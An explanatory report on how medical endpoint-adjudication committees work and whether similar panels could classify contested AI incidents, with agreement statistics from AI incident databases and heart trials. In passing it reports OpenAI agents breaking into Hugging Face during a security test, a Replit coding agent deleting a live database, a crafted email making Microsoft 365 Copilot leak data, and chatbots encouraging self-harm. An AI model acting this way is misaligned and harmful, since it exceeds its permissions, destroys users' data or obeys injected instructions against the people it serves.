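# Independent adjudication of contested AI safety incidents

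## What an adjudication committee does and when an AI incident is contested

An adjudication committee is a panel of experts that classifies individual events under written rules, independently of the people who reported them. Clinical trials of heart drugs have used such committees for decades, mostly to decide whether a patient's suspected heart attack, stroke or bleed meets the trial's definition. Artificial intelligence (AI) incidents raise a similar problem when a system does something harmful or alarming and its developer, a regulator and outside researchers classify the event differently. Whether a committee could classify these incidents reliably depends on how the medical committees work and whether a committee can resolve the kinds of disagreement that arise about AI.

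### The path of one suspected heart attack

The cardiologist Kenneth Mahaffey described a typical hard case in a Duke Health news release, *Disagreements Between Clinical Trial Oversight Committees and Physicians can Affect Drug Trial*. A patient arrives at an emergency room with a heart attack and joins a trial. A few hours later the patient has chest pain again, with some changes in the electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and in the blood enzymes that damaged heart muscle releases. Mahaffey said "not all cardiologists would agree" on whether this is a second heart attack, which counts in the trial's results, or a continuation of the first, which does not.

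PURSUIT, an international trial of the anti-clotting drug eptifibatide, had to decide which of thousands of suspected heart attacks among its 10,948 patients were real. *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial* (Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, 2001) describes how it handled them. The doctor at the trial hospital, the site investigator, filled in a standard form and stated whether the patient had suffered a heart attack after joining the trial. A computer program also searched the trial database for raised enzymes, suspicious ECGs, renewed episodes of poor blood supply to the heart and urgent procedures to reopen arteries. It flagged any patient with at least one of these for the committee, whatever the hospital had concluded.

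Staff at the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) then compiled a case file containing the hospital's forms, the discharge summary, the enzyme results, the ECGs and a summary worksheet. Two physicians independently reviewed the file without knowing whether the patient had received the drug or a placebo, and applied the definition in the trial protocol. For pain that returned within 18 hours of an earlier attack, the definition did not use enzyme results. The main criteria were severe pain and a specified shift in the ECG, with at least one of them lasting half an hour or more. Two careful readers can still disagree, for instance over whether the shift is new or left over from the first attack.

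If the two physicians agreed, their label stood. Otherwise, a group of senior cardiologists settled the case by consensus, without knowing the treatment or the result of the first reading. Reviewers could ask for more medical records, and the case then went through review again so that every decision rested on similar documents. As a check, the senior group also read a tenth of the cases on which the first two physicians had agreed, and found no systematic inconsistency. The trial's main result used the committee's label instead of the hospital's. The two labels differed for about one in five suspected heart attacks.

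Other trials use different procedures. *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018) describes two independent reviewers as the most common arrangement at large centres, but adds that no scientific evidence shows which arrangement is best. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015) recommends at least three members who vote separately, so that one dominant member cannot sway the others. By contrast, under the protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, two reviewers discuss the case together, and the chair helps to decide it if they cannot agree. The international guideline on good clinical practice from ICH, the body that harmonises drug regulation across countries, leaves such choices open but calls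 for relevant expertise, managed conflicts of interest, documented decisions and written procedures, which usually take the form of a charter.

### Why trials set up committees

Large heart trials in the 1980s commonly counted deaths, and doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. Adjudication committees became more common in the 1990s, as trials began to count recurrent heart attacks and other less clear-cut events. Regulators had already learned that classifying deaths by cause could also be a problem. Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traces that lesson to the Anturane Reinfarction Trial, which began in 1975 and tested a gout drug in about 1,500 people who had recently survived a heart attack.

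The trial appeared to show a steep fall in sudden deaths during the first six months, with 24 on placebo and 6 on Anturane. Temple (2018) recounts in *Data Quality* that he reviewed about half of the deaths and found numerous apparent classification errors, nearly all in the drug's favour. For example, two patients died after documented second heart attacks during the trial. The trial recorded a death from heart attack for the patient on Anturane, who died 26 days after the attack, but a sudden death for the patient on placebo, who died 20 days after. When Temple finished his half of the files, the count was 18 on placebo and 11 on the drug. The FDA refused approval in 1980, partly because of these apparent errors and partly because the trial had dropped some patients from the analysis after they died.

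Temple did his review alone and knew which treatment each patient had received, so his corrected count is also uncertain. The Anturane trial had committees, including one that assigned the causes of death and another made up of distinguished academics. But it lacked guidance on how to read post-mortem findings, a record of why each death was classified as it was, and a clear account of who knew the treatments. For most of the sudden deaths, the local doctor had thought a new heart attack was the more likely cause. Eminent reviewers without written rules may therefore do worse than the local doctor.

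Adjudication committees today are meant to ensure uniform definitions, freedom from bias and credibility with regulators. Uniformity is hard to achieve because, as Seltzer and colleagues point out, clinicians with similar training at the same institution can legitimately disagree about a single event, and a trial in many countries adds differences in culture and standards of care. Blinding guards against bias by withholding information that adjudicators do not need and that could sway them. ICH recommends it even for trials in which patients and their doctors know the treatment. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) calls adjudication particularly valuable when an outcome is subjective or has a complex definition, and when the treatment is not concealed. A company that reports on its own AI system is in much the same position, since the terms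 are open to argument and the company knows the product is its own.

Regulators take adjudicated results into account when they review a drug, according to Stanford DoM CRH's *Clinical Endpoint Adjudication*, a description of the university's adjudication service. Their trust in those results depends on who sits on the panel. DCRI's *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2024), the summary of a 2021 workshop, records the view of the FDA's Bram Zuckerman that independence requires qualified experts who are free of conflicts of interest and of inappropriate influence from the sponsor or the investigators. Some experts doubt that adjudication is always worth the expense. Those whose discussions Seltzer and colleagues report saw no convincing evidence that committees add significant value for the main outcomes of blinded trials run by cardiologists.

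### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Medicine had a rough shared idea of a heart attack before disputes over borderline cases arose in clinical trials, but there is no such agreement about what counts as an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds the same split in the law. The EU's AI Act mainly covers harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53 also covers some deceptive behaviour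 by a model before anyone is hurt.

The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant sometimes misplaces the decimal point in a drug dose. The defect is a hazard from the day the hospital installs the software. If the assistant proposes ten times the right dose and a nurse notices, that is a near miss. If nobody notices and the patient falls ill, that is an incident. Luck may be the only difference between a near miss and an incident, which is one reason mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

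### Four kinds of dispute

An incident is contested when informed parties classify it differently. They may disagree about what happened, what caused it, which category it belongs to or how severe it was. A committee is more useful for some of these disagreements than for others.

Some incidents are contested because the parties disagree about what happened. A user may say that a chatbot urged him to stop taking his medicine, while the company says its logs contain no such conversation. A committee can judge which account the case file supports, but only an investigator with the power to obtain evidence can search servers, question employees or recover deleted records. PURSUIT's committee rarely lacked the evidence it needed, because the hospitals had agreed to supply their records and the key enzyme values were missing for only 26 patients. AI records are less complete. Sidhu and colleagues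 note that companies deploying a system may be unable to monitor some user inputs, and that the memory systems of AI agents may not preserve enough to reconstruct an incident.

Disputes about cause also tend to need an investigator. If a driverless car brakes too late, the manufacturer may blame a dirty sensor and the regulator may blame the planning software. Someone has to inspect the sensor and rerun the software before a panel can judge between them. A committee can then say which explanation the findings support, though the Anturane deaths are a warning that such judgments are unstable. Temple calls analyses by cause of death "treacherous" and rules them out if the assessors know which treatment each patient received. One remedy is to let adjudicators express doubt. Participants in the workshop that DCRI summarised discussed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a stated level of confidence.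 The AI Incident Database hosts a scheme for classifying technical failures that already does something similar, marking each label as "known" or "potential".

Parties can also agree on all the facts but classify an event differently. The break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a security evaluation in July 2026 might count as a cyberattack, a loss of control or a badly contained test. A committee is well suited to settling such disputes, provided that somebody has defined the categories and said what to do when they overlap. Many of PURSUIT's disagreements were of this type. *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments*, a companion paper from 2001, reviewed the cases in which the hospital and the committee had differed. Where only the hospital had reported a new heart attack, it had usually counted one the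 patient already had on joining the trial. Some apparent disputes over AI incidents arise only because one classification scheme sorts events by cause and another by the harm done, in which case a committee can record both answers.

With severity, it is harder to separate the job of applying a rule from the job of making it. Suppose an AI scheduling tool fails and forty operations are delayed by a week. Nobody dies, but two patients get worse. The hospital calls this a disruption, and a patients' group calls it serious harm to health. If a committee's charter defines "serious", the committee can decide whether the event crosses the severity threshold, the point at which an incident triggers a duty or a response. It has no standing to decide where that threshold should be.

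PURSUIT ran into this limit because its definition of a heart attack included small rises in enzymes that many doctors do not regard as heart attacks in daily practice. The adjudication committee applied the definition, which the trial's steering committee had set in advance. The companion paper later acknowledged that the definition may have been too inclusive. For AI incidents with legal consequences, the steering committee's role belongs to a legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority. That body would also have to decide whether near misses count, and whether a failure that recurs in a thousand conversations is one incident or a thousand, a question that Sidhu and colleagues list as open.

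### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Suppose that two raters each judge the same 100 incidents as serious or not serious, with these results:

| | Rater B: serious | Rater B: not serious | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rater A: serious | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Rater A: not serious | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 incidents, so their raw agreement is 85%. This overstates how consistently they judge incidents, because most incidents are not serious and two people who mostly answer "not serious" will often agree by chance. Rater A answers "serious" 18% of the time and rater B 17%. If each assigned labels at random at those rates, both would answer "serious" for about 3% of incidents (0.18 × 0.17) and "not serious" for about 68% (0.82 × 0.83), so they would agree on about 71% by chance.

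Kappa expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The value of 0.48 is consistent with the table, in which at least one rater called 25 incidents serious but both did so for only 10 of them. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the raters had agreed that 42 incidents were serious and 43 were not, and had split on the same 15, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70. Kappas from collections with very different shares of serious incidents are therefore not directly comparable.

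Kappa measures the reliability of classifications (whether repeated ones agree) but not their validity (whether they are correct). Two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example because they read the same slanted case file.

When the truth is known, sensitivity and specificity measure how closely a rater's labels match it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the rater labels as cases, and specificity is the share of non-cases that the rater labels as non-cases. If 20 of 100 incidents are serious and a rater catches 16 of them, sensitivity is 80%. If the rater also labels 76 of the other 80 as not serious, specificity is 95%. Even with these figures, most of the incidents a rater flags can be false alarms when serious incidents are rare. If 20 of 1,000 incidents are serious, the same rater would catch 16 and raise 49 false alarms.

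The truth is seldom known in a contested case, so researchers check classifications indirectly. PURSUIT used later deaths. Mortality was lowest when the hospital and committee agreed that a patient had not had a new heart attack, and highest when they agreed that the patient had. In the disputed cases, mortality between 30 days and six months rose more when only the committee had identified a heart attack than when only the hospital had reported one. The companion paper took this as a sign that the committee's extra cases mattered medically, even though some rested on doubtful enzyme readings. Most AI incidents have no comparable later outcome, so a committee classifying them could reach a high kappa without anyone being able to tell whether its labels were right.

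## How consistently AI incidents are classified today

Public collections list thousands of AI incidents, most with some label for harm, cause or severity. The organisers of these collections have published very little on how often two people labelling the same incident agree. The few figures come mostly from small samples, and the lowest is for severity of harm.

### Who labels the incidents and what they ask

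Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The database's definition of an incident requires only an "alleged" harm or near harm, so the editors can list a contested incident without settling the dispute. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined it for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026).

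Separate groups classify the entries in more detail using taxonomies, which are sets of categories and questions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most prominent. The database then held more than 750 incidents, of which one taxonomy covered 214 and the other 188.

The larger of the two comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and records what harm occurred. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm as actual or potential harm that an AI system's behaviour directly causes to a person, place or thing. Annotators separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as biased treatment or a violation of civil rights. They also divide tangible harm into harm that occurred,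 near misses, and what CSET calls harm issues, which are similar to the OECD's hazards.

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently. Colleagues then review the labels, and a random selection goes through a further quality check. This resembles the paired readings in the PURSUIT heart trial, and it should produce the data needed to calculate a kappa. But the published accounts describe the annotators' disagreements only in words. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm and were most consistent about deaths. One difficult case was an automated camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress.

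Clearer definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because, as Paeth and colleagues note, annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. CSET also stopped asking annotators to record whether an intangible harm happened or merely could have happened, because news reports often lack the detail to tell. Dropping the question avoids inconsistent answers, but a committee could not do this if a legal duty depended on whether harm had occurred.

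The other taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), classifies incidents by the system's purpose, the techniques it used and the technical fault that led to the incident. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and save the passage they relied on and their reasons for choosing the label. A later reader can therefore check the decision, which was impossible for many of the deaths in the Anturane trial. GMF fits poorly when nothing technical went wrong, as when someone uses a working image generator to make a deepfake.

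AIAAIC, a separate repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, relies on volunteers for its harm taxonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine types of harm, including physical, psychological and environmental. Annotators may choose as many as apply and mark each one as actual or potential. In early 2024, the volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with any number of raters. The group used it to find definitions on which annotators disagreed, then rewrote those definitions.

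The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to classify clusters of news articles as incidents, hazards or neither. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. They also point out that it groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later may appear as a second incident.

Differences over what counts as one incident can matter far more than disagreements about how to label it. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model found 12 matching entries but estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six entries were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three were composite stories, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users.

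The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarises each incident, lists the harms and labels the type of risk and its cause. In a separate step, it rates severity in ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. As a simple form of blinding, the model receives only the structured list of harms for this step, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tracker also assigns each incident one of four risk levels based on the EU's AI Act (minimal, limited, high or unacceptable). Early spot-checks suggested that the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

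### The MIT pilot

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on severity, from a small test the tracker's team ran to see whether language models could match expert reviewers. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents. The team chose one incident from each of seven risk domains, plus one more from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers worked from the same instructions as the models and used only the reports in the database.

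They classified each incident under five taxonomies. Harm severity required ten ratings, one for each category of harm. The causal taxonomy required three, including whether the harm was intentional and when in the system's life it arose. The EU risk level, risk domain and subdomain required one each.

The reviewers' agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. This measure gives partial credit for near misses. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a 1 against a 4 is penalized nine times as heavily as a 2 against a 3. Even with partial credit, agreement on the usual verbal scale was only "fair" for severity and "moderate" for the EU risk level. MIT suggests that likely reasons include differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that call for judgment.

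The severity figure is less reliable than its 100 pairs of ratings would suggest, because they came from only 10 incidents. Reviewers who agree or disagree on one rating of an incident tend to do the same on its other ratings. For example, a report might say that a chatbot exposed medical records. If one reviewer takes this to mean that strangers read them, and the other that a researcher found the flaw in time, that single difference will probably lead them to different ratings for privacy, civil rights and financial loss. Agreements can also cluster, since both reviewers will give the chatbot a zero for environmental damage and for damage to infrastructure.

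A common approximation shows how much information this can cost:

effective number of ratings = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The effective number of independent ratings is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of ratings, m is the number per incident and r is how strongly results within an incident are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 100 ratings, ten per incident and an r of 0.3 (an invented value, since the pilot does not report one), the effective number is 100 / 3.7, or about 27. If r were 1, it would be 10. Adding categories of harm would not solve this, because the pilot would still have covered only 10 incidents.

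Pooling the ten categories also hides what the reviewers disagreed about. They may have agreed that a harm occurred but differed over its severity, or one of them may have seen no harm at all. A charter would need a different remedy for each kind of disagreement.

The uncertainty is easier to see for the taxonomies with one rating per incident. If two reviewers agreed on 7 out of 10 incidents, their long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, so MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The pilot is good evidence that informed reviewers can disagree substantially about severity, but weak evidence of how much they usually disagree.

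### How the language models compared

After rating the incidents separately, the two reviewers discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels. The team then compared labels from eight language models with the consensus. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on harm severity, risk domain and cause without any change to their instructions. On the subdomain, the models that fell short missed the human level by about one incident. The models did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict.

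The team asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations for their EU ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five taxonomies. But the team had developed the clarifications on the same 10 incidents it used to test them. When several versions are compared on so few cases, the best score can reflect luck as well as better wording. MIT acknowledges the problem and plans to check the revised instructions on incidents held back for that purpose.

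The comparison also favours the models because the human figure measures agreement between two reviewers' first impressions, while each model's score measures its agreement with labels that two people had discussed and corrected. Those labels should contain fewer errors, so a model no more reliable than a single reviewer could score above the human level. On severity, the human level was only 0.31, so reaching it is a modest achievement.

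The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average across the taxonomies, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Yet Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly exceeded the human level on severity. A model may therefore score well in one run and still give unstable labels, which matters for any committee considering a language model as a member.

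### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools or with delegated authority. The team searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked every record. Because the second person could see the existing labels, the team reports no agreement statistic. Such a check can catch mistakes, but a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it without considering which label they would have chosen.

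The registry is unusually careful about what counts as harm. In 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, and a paper about the attack called it a "real-world" exploit. Kumar and colleagues label the attack a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, and they count that as realised harm. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collect and how they label them.

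Each of the 487 records states who or what acted. In 380 of them, the agent did. In most of the others, someone attacked the AI system or a person acted on its output. The team marked 113 of the 487 records, almost a quarter, as debatable on this point. For example, if an agent proposes a destructive command and an engineer approves it without reading it, either could count as having acted.

To see how much these judgments matter, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share of agent-caused events that involved realised harm. Their published totals imply that roughly 56 of the 113 debatable records involved realised harm. The share is lowest if all the debatable records without realised harm are counted as agent-caused and all those with it are left out, and highest if the reverse is done.

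| Treatment of the debatable records | Records in which the agent acted | Of these, with realised harm | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the registry's labels | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| Leave out all debatable records | 315 | 100 | 32% |
| Assign them to give the lowest share | about 372 | 100 | 27% |
| Assign them to give the highest share | about 371 | about 156 | 42% |

The 27% and 42% figures are outer limits, because nobody would seriously assign every debatable record to suit one conclusion. Even so, disagreement about a single label can move the result by 15 percentage points, even when everyone agrees on whether harm occurred. Leaving out the debatable records hardly changes the share, but that doesn't show the labels are right. None of these percentages measures how often agents cause harm in use, because the registry includes many vulnerabilities and research demonstrations that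 hurt nobody.

### Other published figures

The largest relevant test is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1,331 incidents involving children. Two team members labelled incidents independently, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 before resolving differences. Each incident received one main cause, one category of harm to the individual and a separate category of wider harm to society. If reports did not make clear whether harm had fully occurred, the annotators could flag a plausible worst case.

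*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) tested a reporting form for AI security incidents. Three of the form's designers filled it in for the same five incidents. The team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels the raters share by the total number of different labels they use. Unlike kappa, the index does not correct for agreement by chance.

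*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined a narrower set of incidents, 156 failures in services that run AI models. Engineers tested and refined their labelling rules on about a fifth of the incidents, then assigned each failure to one of four causes, such as faulty infrastructure or a badly configured model. The team then relabelled 31 incidents to check the results.

| Source | What the raters classified | Incidents compared | Agreement |
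|---|---|---:|---|
| MIT | Severity of harm | 10 | weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT | EU risk level | 10 | weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Plausible worst case | 150 | kappa 0.58 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Main cause | 150 | alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 | alpha 0.73 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | All fields of a security report | 5 | Jaccard index 0.71 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Cause of a service failure | 31 | kappa 0.89 |

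The table is not a strict ranking because the statistics differ. By a common convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, while an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about causes as provisional. Their annotators had the most trouble telling improper use from malicious use, and breaches of social norms from breaches of governance rules.

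Some of this disagreement arises because annotators have to choose a single label. Jiao and colleagues' collection includes an incident in which a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They classify the harm as a loss of freedom, because he had no physical injury, and the main cause as an unreliable system. They also note that nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded, and another annotator could reasonably call that missing check the main cause. A committee could record both causes, or its charter could specify which takes priority.

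The harm fields also caused the most disagreement among the three people who tested the security form. Two of them had much less experience classifying harm than the third, and the team concluded that they needed guidelines. Bieringer and colleagues add that whoever reports an incident may struggle to judge its consequences, and suggest a committee or an internal risk team as a possible solution. When they tried ChatGPT on the form, its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, but this was an early test of an older system.

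Agreement was much higher for the service failures, probably for more than one reason. The four causes were technical and fairly distinct, and the raters were engineers with a tested rulebook. They also did not have to decide whether someone's distress or loss of rights counted as serious harm. Their kappa is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00), but even the lower end is well above the MIT reviewers' figure for severity.

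Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to extract from articles what companies, courts and regulators did after an incident. In a check of 100 articles, a second language model judged 86.7% of the extracted statements faithful to the source. This result is evidence of how accurately a model extracts information from an article, but it is little evidence of whether two experts would agree on an incident's severity.

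None of these teams selected incidents because informed parties disputed them. MIT chose its 10 to cover different types of risk, and Jiao and colleagues drew their 150 at random. Many of the raters had also helped design the categories they applied. Outsiders judging contested incidents could well agree less, but no published study of AI incidents has measured their agreement.

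## How often expert adjudicators disagree in medicine

Medical researchers have measured agreement on tens of thousands of events, far more than anyone has for AI incidents. Their figures are easy to misread because some compare a committee with the hospital that reported the event, some compare two adjudicators on one committee, and some compare two committees. A hospital doctor has examined the patient and may know which treatment they received, while the committee has only the case file, so their disagreements may reflect different information as well as different judgment.

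### The committee and the hospital

STABILITY, a trial of the heart drug darapladib, enrolled 15,828 patients with stable coronary heart disease. Its committee reviewed 7,096 events that hospitals had reported and confirmed 71.8% of them, according to *Characterization of cardiovascular clinical events and impact of event adjudication* (Held, White and colleagues, 2018). Agreement was above 80% for causes of death and nonfatal heart attacks. But the committee confirmed only half of the admissions for heart failure and a quarter of those for unstable angina, which is worsening chest pain without the rise in blood enzymes that marks a heart attack. The trial had told hospitals to report every potential event, so they probably reported some that they doubted. A committee that reviews only reported events also cannot count those that hospitals missed.

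*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in seven trials with 46,691 patients. Committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the cardiovascular deaths that hospitals reported, but only 62% to 88% of the heart failure admissions. The hospitals may still have been right about the admissions that committees rejected. In one of the trials, PARADIGM-HF, 37% of patients whose first heart failure admission was confirmed later died, compared with 36% of those whose first admission was rejected. Wandel and colleagues note that a committee may reject a real event because the paperwork lacks the detail needed to meet a strict definition.

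GLASSY added a committee to a trial that had planned to rely on the hospitals' own reports. It covered 7,585 patients at the 20 hospitals that had recruited the most. Hospital staff and committee members used the same definitions, and the staff had training and a telephone hotline. A computer also searched the trial's forms for events the hospitals had not reported, and a cardiologist removed those that clearly did not qualify. *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY* (Leonardi, 2021) gives the agreement for four types of event. The last column shows the kappa that the published counts imply.

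| Type of event | Suspected events | Raw agreement | Gwet's coefficient | Implied kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bleeding | 1,712 | 77% | 0.71 | −0.02 |
| Stroke | 112 | 70% | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Heart attack | 374 | 70% | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Clot in a stent | 197 | 59% | 0.39 | −0.21 |

Gwet's coefficient and kappa differ only in how they estimate agreement by chance. The hospitals and the committee each counted 77% of the suspected heart attacks as real. At that rate, the estimated chance agreement is 65% under kappa (0.77² + 0.23²) and 35% under Gwet's formula for two categories (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The same raw agreement of 70% therefore looks poor by kappa and fair by Gwet's coefficient.

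The kappas near or below zero reflect how the cases were selected and do not mean that hospital doctors were guessing. The comparison included only patients whom someone or the computer search suspected of having an event, which removed nearly all the easy agreements. The committee also confirmed 87% of the unreported events found by the search and 88% of the reported ones, so within this set of cases, whether a hospital had reported an event barely predicted the committee's decision.

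PURSUIT selected cases for review more broadly, and its committee confirmed only 28% of 5,005 suspected heart attacks. The counts that Mahaffey and colleagues published imply a kappa of about 0.44, compared with 0.15 in GLASSY. Much of that difference may come from how the two trials selected cases. An agreement figure for AI incidents would mean little without information on how the incidents were selected.

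The disagreements in PURSUIT also mostly ran in one direction. In 816 patients, the committee found a heart attack that the hospital had not reported, while in 167 the hospital reported one that the committee did not find. *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* attributes many of these disagreements to doctors' reluctance to diagnose a heart attack in patients they are treating, even when the trial's definition calls for it. AI developers may be at least as reluctant to apply the more serious label to incidents involving their own systems.

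The type of event is only a rough guide to how often a hospital and a committee will agree. Agreement tends to be relatively high for deaths and relatively low for unstable angina and clots in stents, but the order in between varies. Hospitals in GLASSY agreed with the committee more often about bleeding than about heart attacks. Agreement about stroke was poor in GLASSY, but *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reports agreement of 90% or 91% in three stroke trials, one of which counted stroke together with other events.

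### Two adjudicators on the same committee

Trials can check a committee's consistency whenever two members read the same case separately, but they do not always do so. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* acknowledges that POINT, a stroke-prevention trial, did not readjudicate any decided cases to see whether the answers would change.

Some of the best figures come from CLARICOR, a trial in patients with stable coronary heart disease. For each case, two of three cardiologists, chosen at random, reviewed the file without knowing the treatment. If they disagreed, the third had to pick the more likely of their two answers. Across 5,475 nonfatal events, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 depending on the pair (Kjoller, Hilden and colleagues, 2012, *Good interobserver agreement was attainable on outcome adjudication*). The third reviewer overruled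 4% to 10% of each cardiologist's classifications.

The causes of the 362 deaths were harder to agree on. Kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, and the third cardiologist overruled 9% to 12% of classifications. Kjoller and colleagues also tried treating stable angina, unstable angina and heart attack as a single category. This barely improved agreement, since merging removes only disagreements between the merged categories.

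*Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies* reports a second review of 139 hospital stays. Agreement between adjudicators, measured by kappa, was 0.94 on whether the patient had COVID-19 and 0.86 on whether it had caused pneumonia, but 0.60 on whether it had caused a heart attack. The adjudicators agreed on four such heart attacks and disagreed on five. Judgments about cause can evidently be reliable when there is a test for the disease and its effect is well known, as with COVID-19 and pneumonia.

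### Two committees on the same events

A company or regulator that disputes a committee's decision will want to know whether another committee would have decided the same way. Few trials can show this, because it requires paying for adjudication twice. Two diabetes trials repeated their adjudication after the FDA raised questions about their results.

TECOS tested the diabetes drug sitagliptin. After feedback from the FDA, the manufacturer, Merck, hired the TIMI Study Group, an academic research organisation, to reclassify events that a committee led by Duke had already decided. The new adjudicators followed the original charter with small additions, and they knew neither the treatment nor the earlier verdict. Scirica, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, compare the results for 998 possible admissions for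 heart failure:

| | TIMI: heart failure | TIMI: not heart failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Duke: heart failure | 590 | 102 | 692 |
| Duke: not heart failure | 71 | 235 | 306 |
| Total | 661 | 337 | 998 |

The committees agreed on 82.7% of cases (a kappa of about 0.60). They disagreed on 173, but because the changes went in both directions, the total number of heart failure admissions fell by only 31. This is reassuring for a drug trial, which depends on totals, but would be less so for a company whose legal duties depended on the label given to one incident.

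Scirica and colleagues consider this level of agreement high and give several reasons for the remaining differences. The reviews took place more than five years apart, and TIMI often had additional records. Duke had used a computer algorithm for part of the work. Committees also develop their own conventions for difficult cases, even under a shared definition. Scirica and colleagues add that there is no way to determine which committee was correct when they disagreed.

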